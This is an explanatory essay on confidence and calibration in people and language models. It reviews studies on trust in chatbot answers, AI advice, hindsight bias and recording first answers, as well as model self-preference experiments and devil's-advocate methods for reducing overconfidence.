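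Citations may also be a poor guide to an answer's reliability. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports on a test in which the start-up Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum AI concluded that the answers that looked most professional and best sourced were also the most likely to contain factual errors. This is weak evidence, because Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, and a polished answer may make more claims that could be wrong.

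### Trust in a chatbot's explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. The researchers asked a model to explain the answer it rated most likely, whether or not that answer was right. Participants read the question and the explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which participants couldn't see. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

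About 40 people judged answers from each of three models that are now old. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a discrimination score of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The participants scored only 0.59 or 0.60, slightly better than chance. People who thought they knew a lot about a topic were not detectably better at judging the answers than people who didn't.

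The participants also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would look overconfident here, like the students who faced quiz questions full of exceptions. But expecting too much of a model in general doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

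In a second experiment, with 179 other participants, the models wrote nine versions of each explanation. Each version combined "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" with long reasons, short reasons or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants had more confidence in answers with more certain wording, and in those with longer explanations. The extra length didn't help them spot errors, since their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Oskamp's judges had likewise grown more confident, but no more accurate, as they read more about Joseph Kidd.

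Different people had seen different versions of the same answer, so the researchers could select the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were much better calibrated, and people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This only simulated a chatbot whose wording reliably matches its confidence. People who used a real one might learn to rely on the wording more, or might stop noticing it. The method also needs a confidence figure that tracks correctness, and the percentage a model gives when asked may partly reflect how ready it is to commit to an answer.

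Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments of the model but didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up, ask somebody else or leave the question open, but these participants had to choose an option and mostly knew too little to find a better one.

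### How sure a machine seems

People may also start with different expectations of a machine and a person. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested this in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. Participants watched an agent choose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then guessed how confident the agent was, from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as another person in some blocks of trials and as a robot in others, but generated its choices and response times the same way in both.

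The participants used sensible cues to judge how confident the agent was. In the first experiment, their ratings averaged 55 when the agent chose correctly and 45 when it didn't, and they rated faster choices higher. But they also thought the robot was more confident than the person, and this difference appeared in most of the later experiments.

| Task and description of the machine | Confidence attributed to machine | Confidence attributed to person |
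|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, robot with human-like timing | 54 | 46 |
| Faint pattern, robot with fast, regular timing | 64 | 52 |
| Faint pattern, computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Which country has more people, computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |
| Emotion shown by a face, computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

On the emotion task, whichever agent people watched second got the higher rating, and the two effects cancelled out. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at detecting patterns but not at reading faces. To test whether such expectations matter, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. They then set both algorithms' accuracy to 65%. Participants still rated the one that had been more accurate as more confident, by 59 to 55. The algorithms' reputations continued to affect people's ratings even after the change in accuracy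 had made those reputations a poor guide.

Colombatto and Fleming call the difference an "illusion of confidence", but it may be reasonable to expect a machine to be surer at a task that suits machines. In the first experiment, the difference was largest at the start and shrank as people watched. The ratings also measured how sure an agent seemed, not how likely it was to be right, and an observer can think someone is both certain and wrong.

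Another experiment measured trust more directly by letting participants change their choice of patch after seeing an adviser's choice. They changed it in 30% of disagreements, and did so more often when the adviser was an algorithm than when it was a person, although both were equally accurate. The researchers didn't ask how confident these advisers seemed, so the result doesn't show that apparent confidence caused the extra trust. They planned these experiments between 2022 and 2024 and used simple agents that gave no explanations, so the numbers may not carry over to chatbots.

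### Advice that is nearly always wrong

An answer from a chatbot can also change how sure people are of themselves. In a preprint, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong.

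In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also measured accuracy and put money at stake for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the model's answer appeared automatically.

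| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

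Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. When nothing was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If we read these ratings as percentages, people without AI were about as confident as they were accurate, while people with AI were overconfident by about 66 points. People without AI declined to answer more often, which may have lowered their average. Even if they had rated their confidence at 0 on every question they declined, their average on the rest would have been only about 36.

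Money made people more careful in Study 2. They consulted the model on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%, but their confidence barely changed, at 73.5. Under the payment rule, people with AI would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without it. The researchers had predicted that when AI was available, stakes would do less to make people decline, but none of the three experiments showed this.

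Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation: people may be overconfident, with no change in their threshold. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who is about 74% confident should answer.

It is harder to say whether that confidence was unreasonable. The researchers argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable on these questions, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right has a reason to believe it about a football shirt, much as Georgie had a reason to believe her textbook. When the researchers tried three newer models in July 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), the models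 often got the questions right, although all three failed on the hardest, about a character's car. The experiments therefore show what happens when people get bad advice they can't recognise as bad, but they don't show whether AI makes people less accurate overall.

The experiments also can't show that the effect is special to AI, because no group got the same wrong answers from a person or a website. Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, while these participants seemed to outsource their judgment altogether. But an older experiment suggests that other sources can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking claims had an average confidence above 0.6 even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with retrieved passages than with a model's explanations.

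### Answers that change from day to day

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once can't tell whether it would have answered differently the day before. Full Fact found that the chatbots it tested answered many of its 22 questions accurately, and that none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive ones. But when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. In mid-September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

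Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that chatbots' answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet, TRT Haber reports. If so, readers can't use the tone to tell whether an answer is right. Asking again might expose the football error, but it wouldn't expose an error that a chatbot repeats. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the current weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

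Full Fact describes the clear failures of consistency as a handful of cases, so its examples show that such errors happen but not how common they are in everyday use. Google DeepMind's test Humanity's First Exam measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4%. A model can therefore deserve its good reputation and still sometimes get a particular easy question wrong.

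### The case for trusting confident sources

Confidence is still worth considering, because people are usually more confident when they are right. Colombatto and Fleming cite research in which groups made better decisions than individuals only when their members shared how confident they were. When two members disagree, this can help the group tell which one is guessing.

Ignoring confidence also wastes effort, because someone who has time to check only some of a colleague's answers should start with the ones the colleague hesitated over. But a chatbot that hedged every answer would be as uninformative as one that never hedged, and people might also ignore its good answers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that low or badly calibrated confidence led users to reject an AI system's suggestions even when they were accurate.

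A source's confidence is more useful for choosing among its own answers than for choosing between sources. If listeners go by confidence alone, a person who claims to be 95% sure of everything will win every disagreement with an equally accurate person who says 70%. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites studies showing that people are more likely to ask for advice from someone who seems confident, which gives advisers a reason to sound sure. Listeners have a much better reason to believe a confident answer if they have heard the same source express doubt and have seen that the answers it was unsure of were wrong more often.

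## Keeping first answers visible

Suppose ten people each answer a yes-or-no question alone. Six say yes and four say no. Then they discuss it, and all ten say yes. Anyone who hears only the final answer will think nobody doubted it. If, before the discussion, each person had written down their answer and how confident they were, there would still be a record of the four noes.

*Keeping first answers visible* means that each person or model records an answer, with its confidence, before any discussion, advice or challenge. The record stays beside the final answer and its confidence, and nobody may edit it. People who change their minds should also give their current confidence in their first answer. Someone who moves from 70% confidence in Canberra to 60% in Sydney might now give Canberra 35% or 5%, and the final answer alone doesn't show which.

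It matters who sees the record. The answerer might reread it before giving a final answer, as a doctor might look back at her first diagnosis. The rest of the group might see it, so that everyone knows who disagreed. Or it might go only to a later judge, such as a manager who took no part in the discussion and must decide how far to rely on the result. A judge can read the record after the answer is final, so reading it can't affect the answer.

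### What people remember expecting

People who learn how something turned out tend to think they expected it, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with descriptions of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told only some readers the outcome. Even when he asked those readers to answer as if they didn't know it, they gave it a higher probability than the other readers did.

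*Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* describes how people who know an outcome find explanations that make it look inevitable, which Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". It also describes the view that hindsight bias persists even when people try to avoid it or are warned about it.

Other evidence suggests that people can sometimes undo hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants who judged an event in hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked them to judge the event as if they didn't know the outcome, the average fell to 49%. But a corrected estimate is still a reconstruction, while a written record gives the original figure.

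*Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes three parts of hindsight bias that can occur separately: misremembering one's earlier judgment, thinking the outcome was inevitable, and thinking one could have foreseen it. A record of the earlier judgment corrects only the false memory. A manager can read that she gave a project a 30% chance of failing and still believe its failure was inevitable.

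A record of first answers is also needed to tell whether a discussion improved someone's judgment. Suppose a woman goes from 60% to 90% confident in an answer after a discussion. If she is right, her Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.01. If she is wrong, it worsens from 0.36 to 0.81. The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so changes like this improve her score on average only if the answers are right more than 75% of the time.

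### What discussion does to independent answers

The average of many estimates can be more accurate than almost any one of them. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* gives the classic example of a country fair where people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Errors cancel when the estimates are independent and fall symmetrically around the truth.

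Some simple mathematics shows how much depends on independence. Suppose *n* people make estimates whose errors average zero and have variance *s*², and any two people's errors have correlation *r*. Then

variance of the average's error = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The average of ten independent people's answers has a variance of 0.1*s*². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55*s*², slightly worse than for the average of two independent answers. Discussion can raise the correlation because people take on one another's errors as well as their knowledge.

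Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students to estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime, and to repeat each estimate over several rounds. When students saw other people's estimates between rounds, their own estimates moved closer together and their confidence rose, but the group didn't become correspondingly more accurate.

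Moving towards other people's estimates can still be sensible for each person. Say the true answer is 660°C, and two people estimate 500 and 900, so they are wrong by 160 and 240 degrees. If both switch to the average of 700, each is wrong by only 40. But the average is no better than before, and the 400-degree gap that showed how little they knew has disappeared.

First estimates can also show how best to combine people's answers. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* recorded people's opinions and confidence on 32 questions before any social influence. The estimates typically had a long tail of very high guesses. A few such guesses can pull an average far from the truth but barely affect the median. An analyst can choose the median only if the separate estimates were kept along with the agreed number.

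The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to combine independent judgment with an exchange of views. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, and the experts can then revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But only the first-round answers are independent, so an organiser who publishes just the final median hides the early disagreement.

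Discussion can also improve a group's answer. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* cites groups that predicted stock prices and detected COVID-19 well even though their members were in close contact. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how centralised the group's network is and how the first estimates are distributed. Even someone who expects discussion to help therefore has a reason to keep the first estimates, because they help determine whether it will.

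### Why six out of ten isn't 60%

When ten people split six to four, the split is evidence about the question. Its strength depends on how reliable and how independent the ten people are, so the chance that the majority is right need not be 60%.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each person independently has a 70% chance of being right. As in Griffin and Tversky's coin problem, only the difference between the two counts matters. With two more yeses than noes, the odds in favour of yes are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If each person has only a 60% chance of being right, the probability is 69%.

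The size of the group matters too, even when the share who agree stays at 60%. If 100 people who are each right 60% of the time split 60 to 40 in favor of yes, the 20 extra yeses make the odds more than 3,000 to 1 that yes is correct.

If the people aren't independent, the majority may even be more likely to be wrong. Suppose the six who said yes all copied the same website, which is right 70% of the time. They then count as one source against four, and the probability of yes falls to 7%. *A normative theory of luck* explains that when people copy popular choices, those choices can become more popular and stop reflecting what people privately believe. On a misleading question, such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, most people may be wrong even if nobody copied anyone.

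A judge who sees only the unanimous final vote can make a much bigger mistake. If she treats it as ten independent answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, she will calculate odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. The separate answers supported odds of only 5.4 to 1. Near certainty could be justified if someone produced a proof during the discussion, but the judge should look for that proof instead of counting the votes.

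### Showing a model its own answer

The arguments so far favour letting a judge see the first answers. Showing them to the answerer is riskier because people and models can favour answers they have already given. *Choice-supportive bias* is the tendency to rate an option higher because one has already chosen it.

It is hard to measure this bias in people, since nobody can make them forget their first answer. A language model sees an earlier answer only if someone includes it in the text it receives. In 2025, researchers funded by Google DeepMind took advantage of this in an experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model:

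1. The model chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city. The researchers computed its confidence from its token probabilities, which they had rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.
2. The model received the question again with a message about the advice of another language model, which was fictitious. The message gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was neutral.
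3. The model gave a final answer, either with its first answer in view or without it.

The experiment had 36 conditions, which combined three types of advice, six levels of accuracy and two ways of presenting the question. Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, those rates rose to 39.2% with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Gemma never changed a visible answer after neutral or supporting advice.

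The researchers compared Gemma's confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. If the model is initially 80% confident in its answer, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. Opposing advice from a source that is right 70% of the time should divide those odds by 0.7/0.3, which leaves about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. An ideal observer would therefore keep its first answer. It would change an answer only if the adviser's accuracy were higher than its own confidence.

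Gemma changed its answers much more easily. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice from a 60% accurate source led it to change most answers given with less than 92% confidence. For a 70% accurate source, the threshold was 96%. Even when the source was no better than chance, Gemma changed most answers given with less than 77% confidence, although such advice should have no effect. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only about 10% too far.

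The researchers ran the same test on a larger Gemma model and on GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral advice, answer hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| Neutral advice, answer shown | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Supporting advice, answer hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
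| Supporting advice, answer shown | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| Opposing advice, answer hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Opposing advice, answer shown | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

When the advice was neutral, each model became overconfident if it could see its first answer, even though it had no new information. But when the advice opposed that answer, all three models were closer to the ideal if they could see it, because their bias toward keeping it partly offset their overreaction to criticism. For the larger Gemma model, the two errors cancelled almost exactly.

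This is a reason not to hide first answers automatically, but a poor basis for a general rule. Two errors that cancel on latitude questions may not cancel elsewhere, and GPT-4o remained 25 points underconfident. Also, since the adviser didn't exist, the comparison shows only whether the models responded properly to the accuracy they were told about, not whether seeing the first answer would help a model take real advice.

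Further tests ruled out some simple explanations. To check whether Gemma was just copying, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so its response still depended on the question. In another test, the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, which gave the model all the information it needed. The bias remained. Gemma changed its first answer in 17.2% of trials when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it wasn't.

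But the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible first answer to a different language model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time whether or not it was visible, so the bias depended on the answer appearing to be Gemma's own. A reasoning model, o1-preview, also changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (18.1% of the time, against 42.6% when it was hidden), though the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. All of these models are now old.

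### More confidence in one's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same attachment in newer models. The researchers gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They presented an answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

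On average, the models were more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own. The difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy alone should have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answer.

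The experiment's design partly explains the size of the effect on MMLU. The researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's answer, so three quarters of "its" answers were wrong, and it would never have chosen some of them. If a model normally picks the option it thinks is best, its choice is some evidence for that option, but here the researchers assigned the answers regardless of what the model would have chosen. The wording also differed slightly, since one version asked for a percentage for "your answer" and the other for "the answer".

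The effect was usually smaller on other kinds of questions. The average difference was 10 to 20 points on maths problems, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, and 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking for its confidence. This lowered the expected calibration error on MMLU by 10 to 26 points on average. However, any change that lowers confidence will tend to help when three quarters of the answers are wrong. The researchers measured calibration but not discrimination, so their results don't show whether the method makes it easier to tell which answers are wrong.

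The chat format explains only a small part of these models' overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues examined token probabilities on MMLU and found that post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but calibration error by 13.1 points. Presenting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points to the error. These results from six more models support the pattern in OpenAI's charts for GPT-4.

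### Asking for confidence before the answer

Another way to keep a model from becoming attached to an answer is to ask how confident it is before it answers. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models ten questions at a time and asked them to estimate, without answering any, how many they could get right. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level.

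The usual method is to ask for an answer and a confidence together. Comparing this with a count out of ten changes two things at once, because the count also covers a set of questions instead of a single answer. In the experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, students' estimates of their total score were lower than their confidence in individual answers implied. A fairer comparison is with a third method that Xu and colleagues tried, in which the model answered all ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right.

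| Expected calibration error, average of nine sets (points) | Confidence with each answer | Count after answering | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

(The averages come from the nine separate results for each model. The published table appears to have swapped the averages for Claude and GPT-4o.)

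Asking before the answer helped all three models, even compared with a count taken afterwards, though GPT-4o improved by less than five points. The benefit came mostly from hard questions. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 48.5 points with the usual method to 16.1. On college biology, which was easy for the models, Llama's error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points and Claude's from 4.2 to 17.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make models underconfident on easy tasks.

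A count out of ten also doesn't show which of the ten answers are more likely to be right. The method could give a useful warning before someone hands a model a batch of difficult work, but it can't replace a confidence figure for each first answer. These models date from 2024, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to current ones.

### Whether people should stick to their first answers

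People also become attached to their judgments. In a 2007 experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, people first decided which way a field of moving dots was drifting relative to a reference line, then estimated the exact direction. Their first decision strongly biased their estimates.

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 194 family doctors read the beginning of two patients' cases, gave a diagnosis for each, and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They then saw more information, some of it ambiguous, and gave a final diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 48% of the time, and each extra point of initial certainty lowered the odds of a change by about 20%.

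This might have been reasonable, because more certain doctors may also be right more often. The new information was consistent with the diagnosis that the opening suggested, and this analysis didn't measure the doctors' accuracy. Better evidence of a problem comes from the series of three experiments as a whole, in which more confident doctors also looked for less information and evaluated it with more bias. These results don't show that writing the diagnosis down caused the attachment, because every doctor wrote one down.

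Evidence from exams suggests that people don't change their first answers often enough. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) looked for eraser marks on 1,561 psychology exams and found 3,291 changed answers. About 51% of the changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Yet most students believed they should stick to their first instinct. Kruger and colleagues argued that losing a mark by changing a correct answer is more painful and memorable than losing one by keeping a wrong answer.

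The students had changed only about two answers per exam, presumably ones they had found a reason to doubt, so the result doesn't mean that students should change answers at random. A record of first answers would let students check their own results instead of relying on their most painful memories.

Language models often did worse when told to reconsider everything. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) asked three models to answer questions and then to think again carefully. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 were less accurate the second time, while GPT-4o was not. The two that got worse changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but the difference was too small to prevent a net loss. On questions with two options, a model that is right 68% of the time has slightly more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones,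 so it must change wrong answers at more than twice the rate of right ones to break even.

These models differed greatly in how often they changed their answers. On one set of logic questions, the original GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers and GPT-4o changed 18%, although their accuracy was similar. We can't infer from models this old how often current ones change their answers, but the arithmetic still applies. A second answer shouldn't replace the first just because it came later.

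### Answering before seeing advice

If people see a chatbot's answer first, they may never form their own. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, bad AI advice made people less accurate. Recording people's answers before they saw the advice would have shown who abandoned a correct one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In one version, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. People disliked the designs that helped most. The main comparison combined several designs, so it doesn't show how much answering first helped on its own.

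A later study found that answering first can also make people resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Whether answering first is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right when it and the radiologist disagree.

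Research on doctors gives another reason for caution. Kourtidis and colleagues describe three earlier studies in which doctors became more accurate when they received a list of possible diagnoses at the start of a case, before testing ideas of their own. In their own experiment, doctors committed to a diagnosis before they saw the list. They then changed it 50% of the time, compared with 47% without a list, a difference that was not statistically significant. The studies measured different things, so this is only indirect evidence that the list came too late. Kourtidis and colleagues also warn that doctors who find their own diagnosis on the list may become more confident in it, though the list doesn't confirm it.

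### Showing first answers only to the judge

A possible solution is to save the first answer for the judge but hide it from the answerer. This is easy with a language model. Someone stores the first answer and its confidence, asks the question again with any new information in a fresh conversation, and gives the judge both results.

The Gemma experiment suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. Hiding the answer removed 21 points of overconfidence when the advice was neutral, but when the advice opposed the answer, hiding it left the model 30 points underconfident and led it to change its answer 85% of the time. A judge would see that the model had yielded to the advice, but the final answer might still be worse than the first. Telling the model that its first answer came from another model wouldn't obviously help either, since that removed its tendency to stick with the answer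 but didn't correct its oversensitivity to opposing advice.

The judge could sometimes do the updating instead of the model. If a model is 80% confident and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the judge can calculate that the model's answer has a 63% chance of being right. This requires that the model's confidence is calibrated, the adviser's accuracy is known, and the two don't share errors. If the adviser also gives a reason, such as a mistake in the model's arithmetic, the calculation isn't enough, and somebody has to check the reason.

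People remember their first answers even when the paper is hidden. An organisation could ask a new person to make the final decision from the evidence and show her the earlier answers only afterwards. That would avoid attachment to an earlier choice, but it would take more time and lose whatever the first person learned while working on the question.

The judge may also misuse the record. She might see a change of mind as weakness when it was a sensible response to new evidence, or take the four early noes as proof that the group gave in to pressure. People who know someone will compare their first and final answers might write cautious first answers or refuse to change them.

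None of the experiments described here tested the full arrangement. A direct test would give one group of judges only the final answers and another group both the first and final answers, without letting the answerers see their record. It would compare how accurate and well calibrated the two groups were. For models, it would also need real advice and longer answers, because the Gemma experiment used fictitious advice and a choice between two latitudes.

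## Requiring a devil's advocate

A record of first answers can show that four people out of ten disagreed, but it doesn't make anyone argue their side. A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against the favoured answer, whatever they believe. People can also do this alone by writing down reasons their answer might be wrong before they say how confident they are, which psychologists call *considering the opposite*.

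Both practices are based on the assumption that people who have chosen an answer mostly think of reasons that favour it. If their confidence depends on those reasons, they will be too sure, and considering reasons against the answer should reduce their overconfidence.

### Reasons for and against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in two experiments in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). In the first, 68 people answered ten two-option general knowledge questions and gave their confidence in each answer. They then answered ten more, but before choosing, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated how strong each reason was.

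| | Usual method | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Calibration error (Brier) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by a statistically significant 6.3 points, but 4 of those points came from more correct answers and only 2.3 from lower confidence. The rise in accuracy wasn't statistically significant on its own, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

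The researchers also used the written reasons to see what people based their confidence on. Koriat and colleagues found that the stronger the first reason someone gave for their chosen answer, the more confident they were, with a correlation of 0.66. The strength of the first reason for the other answer had no correlation with confidence (0.00), even though people had just written that reason down and rated it themselves.

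This makes it hard to explain why listing reasons helped at all. The researchers suggest that having to write objections made people less confident in general, but that people still used the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surer of. That would improve calibration but not discrimination.

In the second experiment, 200 new people each answered 30 questions in the usual way and 30 with an added instruction. After choosing an answer to each of the second 30, and before giving their confidence, they wrote the best reason for their answer, the best reason against it, or one of each.

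| | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting reason | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Of these changes, only the fall in calibration error among people who wrote a contradicting reason was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons help. They think people come up with supporting reasons anyway, so asking for one changes nothing.

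The results support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both among people who wrote only a contradicting reason and among those who wrote one reason of each kind. Only one of these falls was statistically significant, but that is poor evidence that the two effects differ. Even with a contradicting reason, overconfidence itself didn't fall significantly.

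People also found the task difficult. Of the 66 people who had to write a contradicting reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. People who wrote one reason of each kind often used the contradicting one just to qualify the supporting one. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each option before choosing, and their calibration didn't improve either. People may need to search thoroughly for objections, as in the first experiment, to do more than add a small caveat to their own case.

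### Later tests

*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that other researchers have had difficulty replicating the 1980 results, and cites studies from 1982 and 1992. Two of the original researchers also came to doubt what such methods achieve. In *Categorical Confidence* (1983), Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein wrote that the few procedures that had reduced overconfidence seemed to be "directive in character" and may not have improved people's feeling for how much they knew. Someone told to list objections might simply take it as a hint to lower her confidence ratings, which would help if she had been overconfident but make the ratings less accurate if she hadn't.

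*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) reported a test on real decisions. The researchers asked 481 American lawyers to choose a case due to go to trial, state the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. Before the estimate, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group of the lawyers (212 in the final sample) to give reasons why they might fail.

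Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups. The lawyers achieved their goals in 57% of cases, so they were overconfident by about 7 points. (The researchers compared each outcome with the goal the lawyer had originally stated. When they asked the lawyers afterwards, 66% said they had succeeded.)

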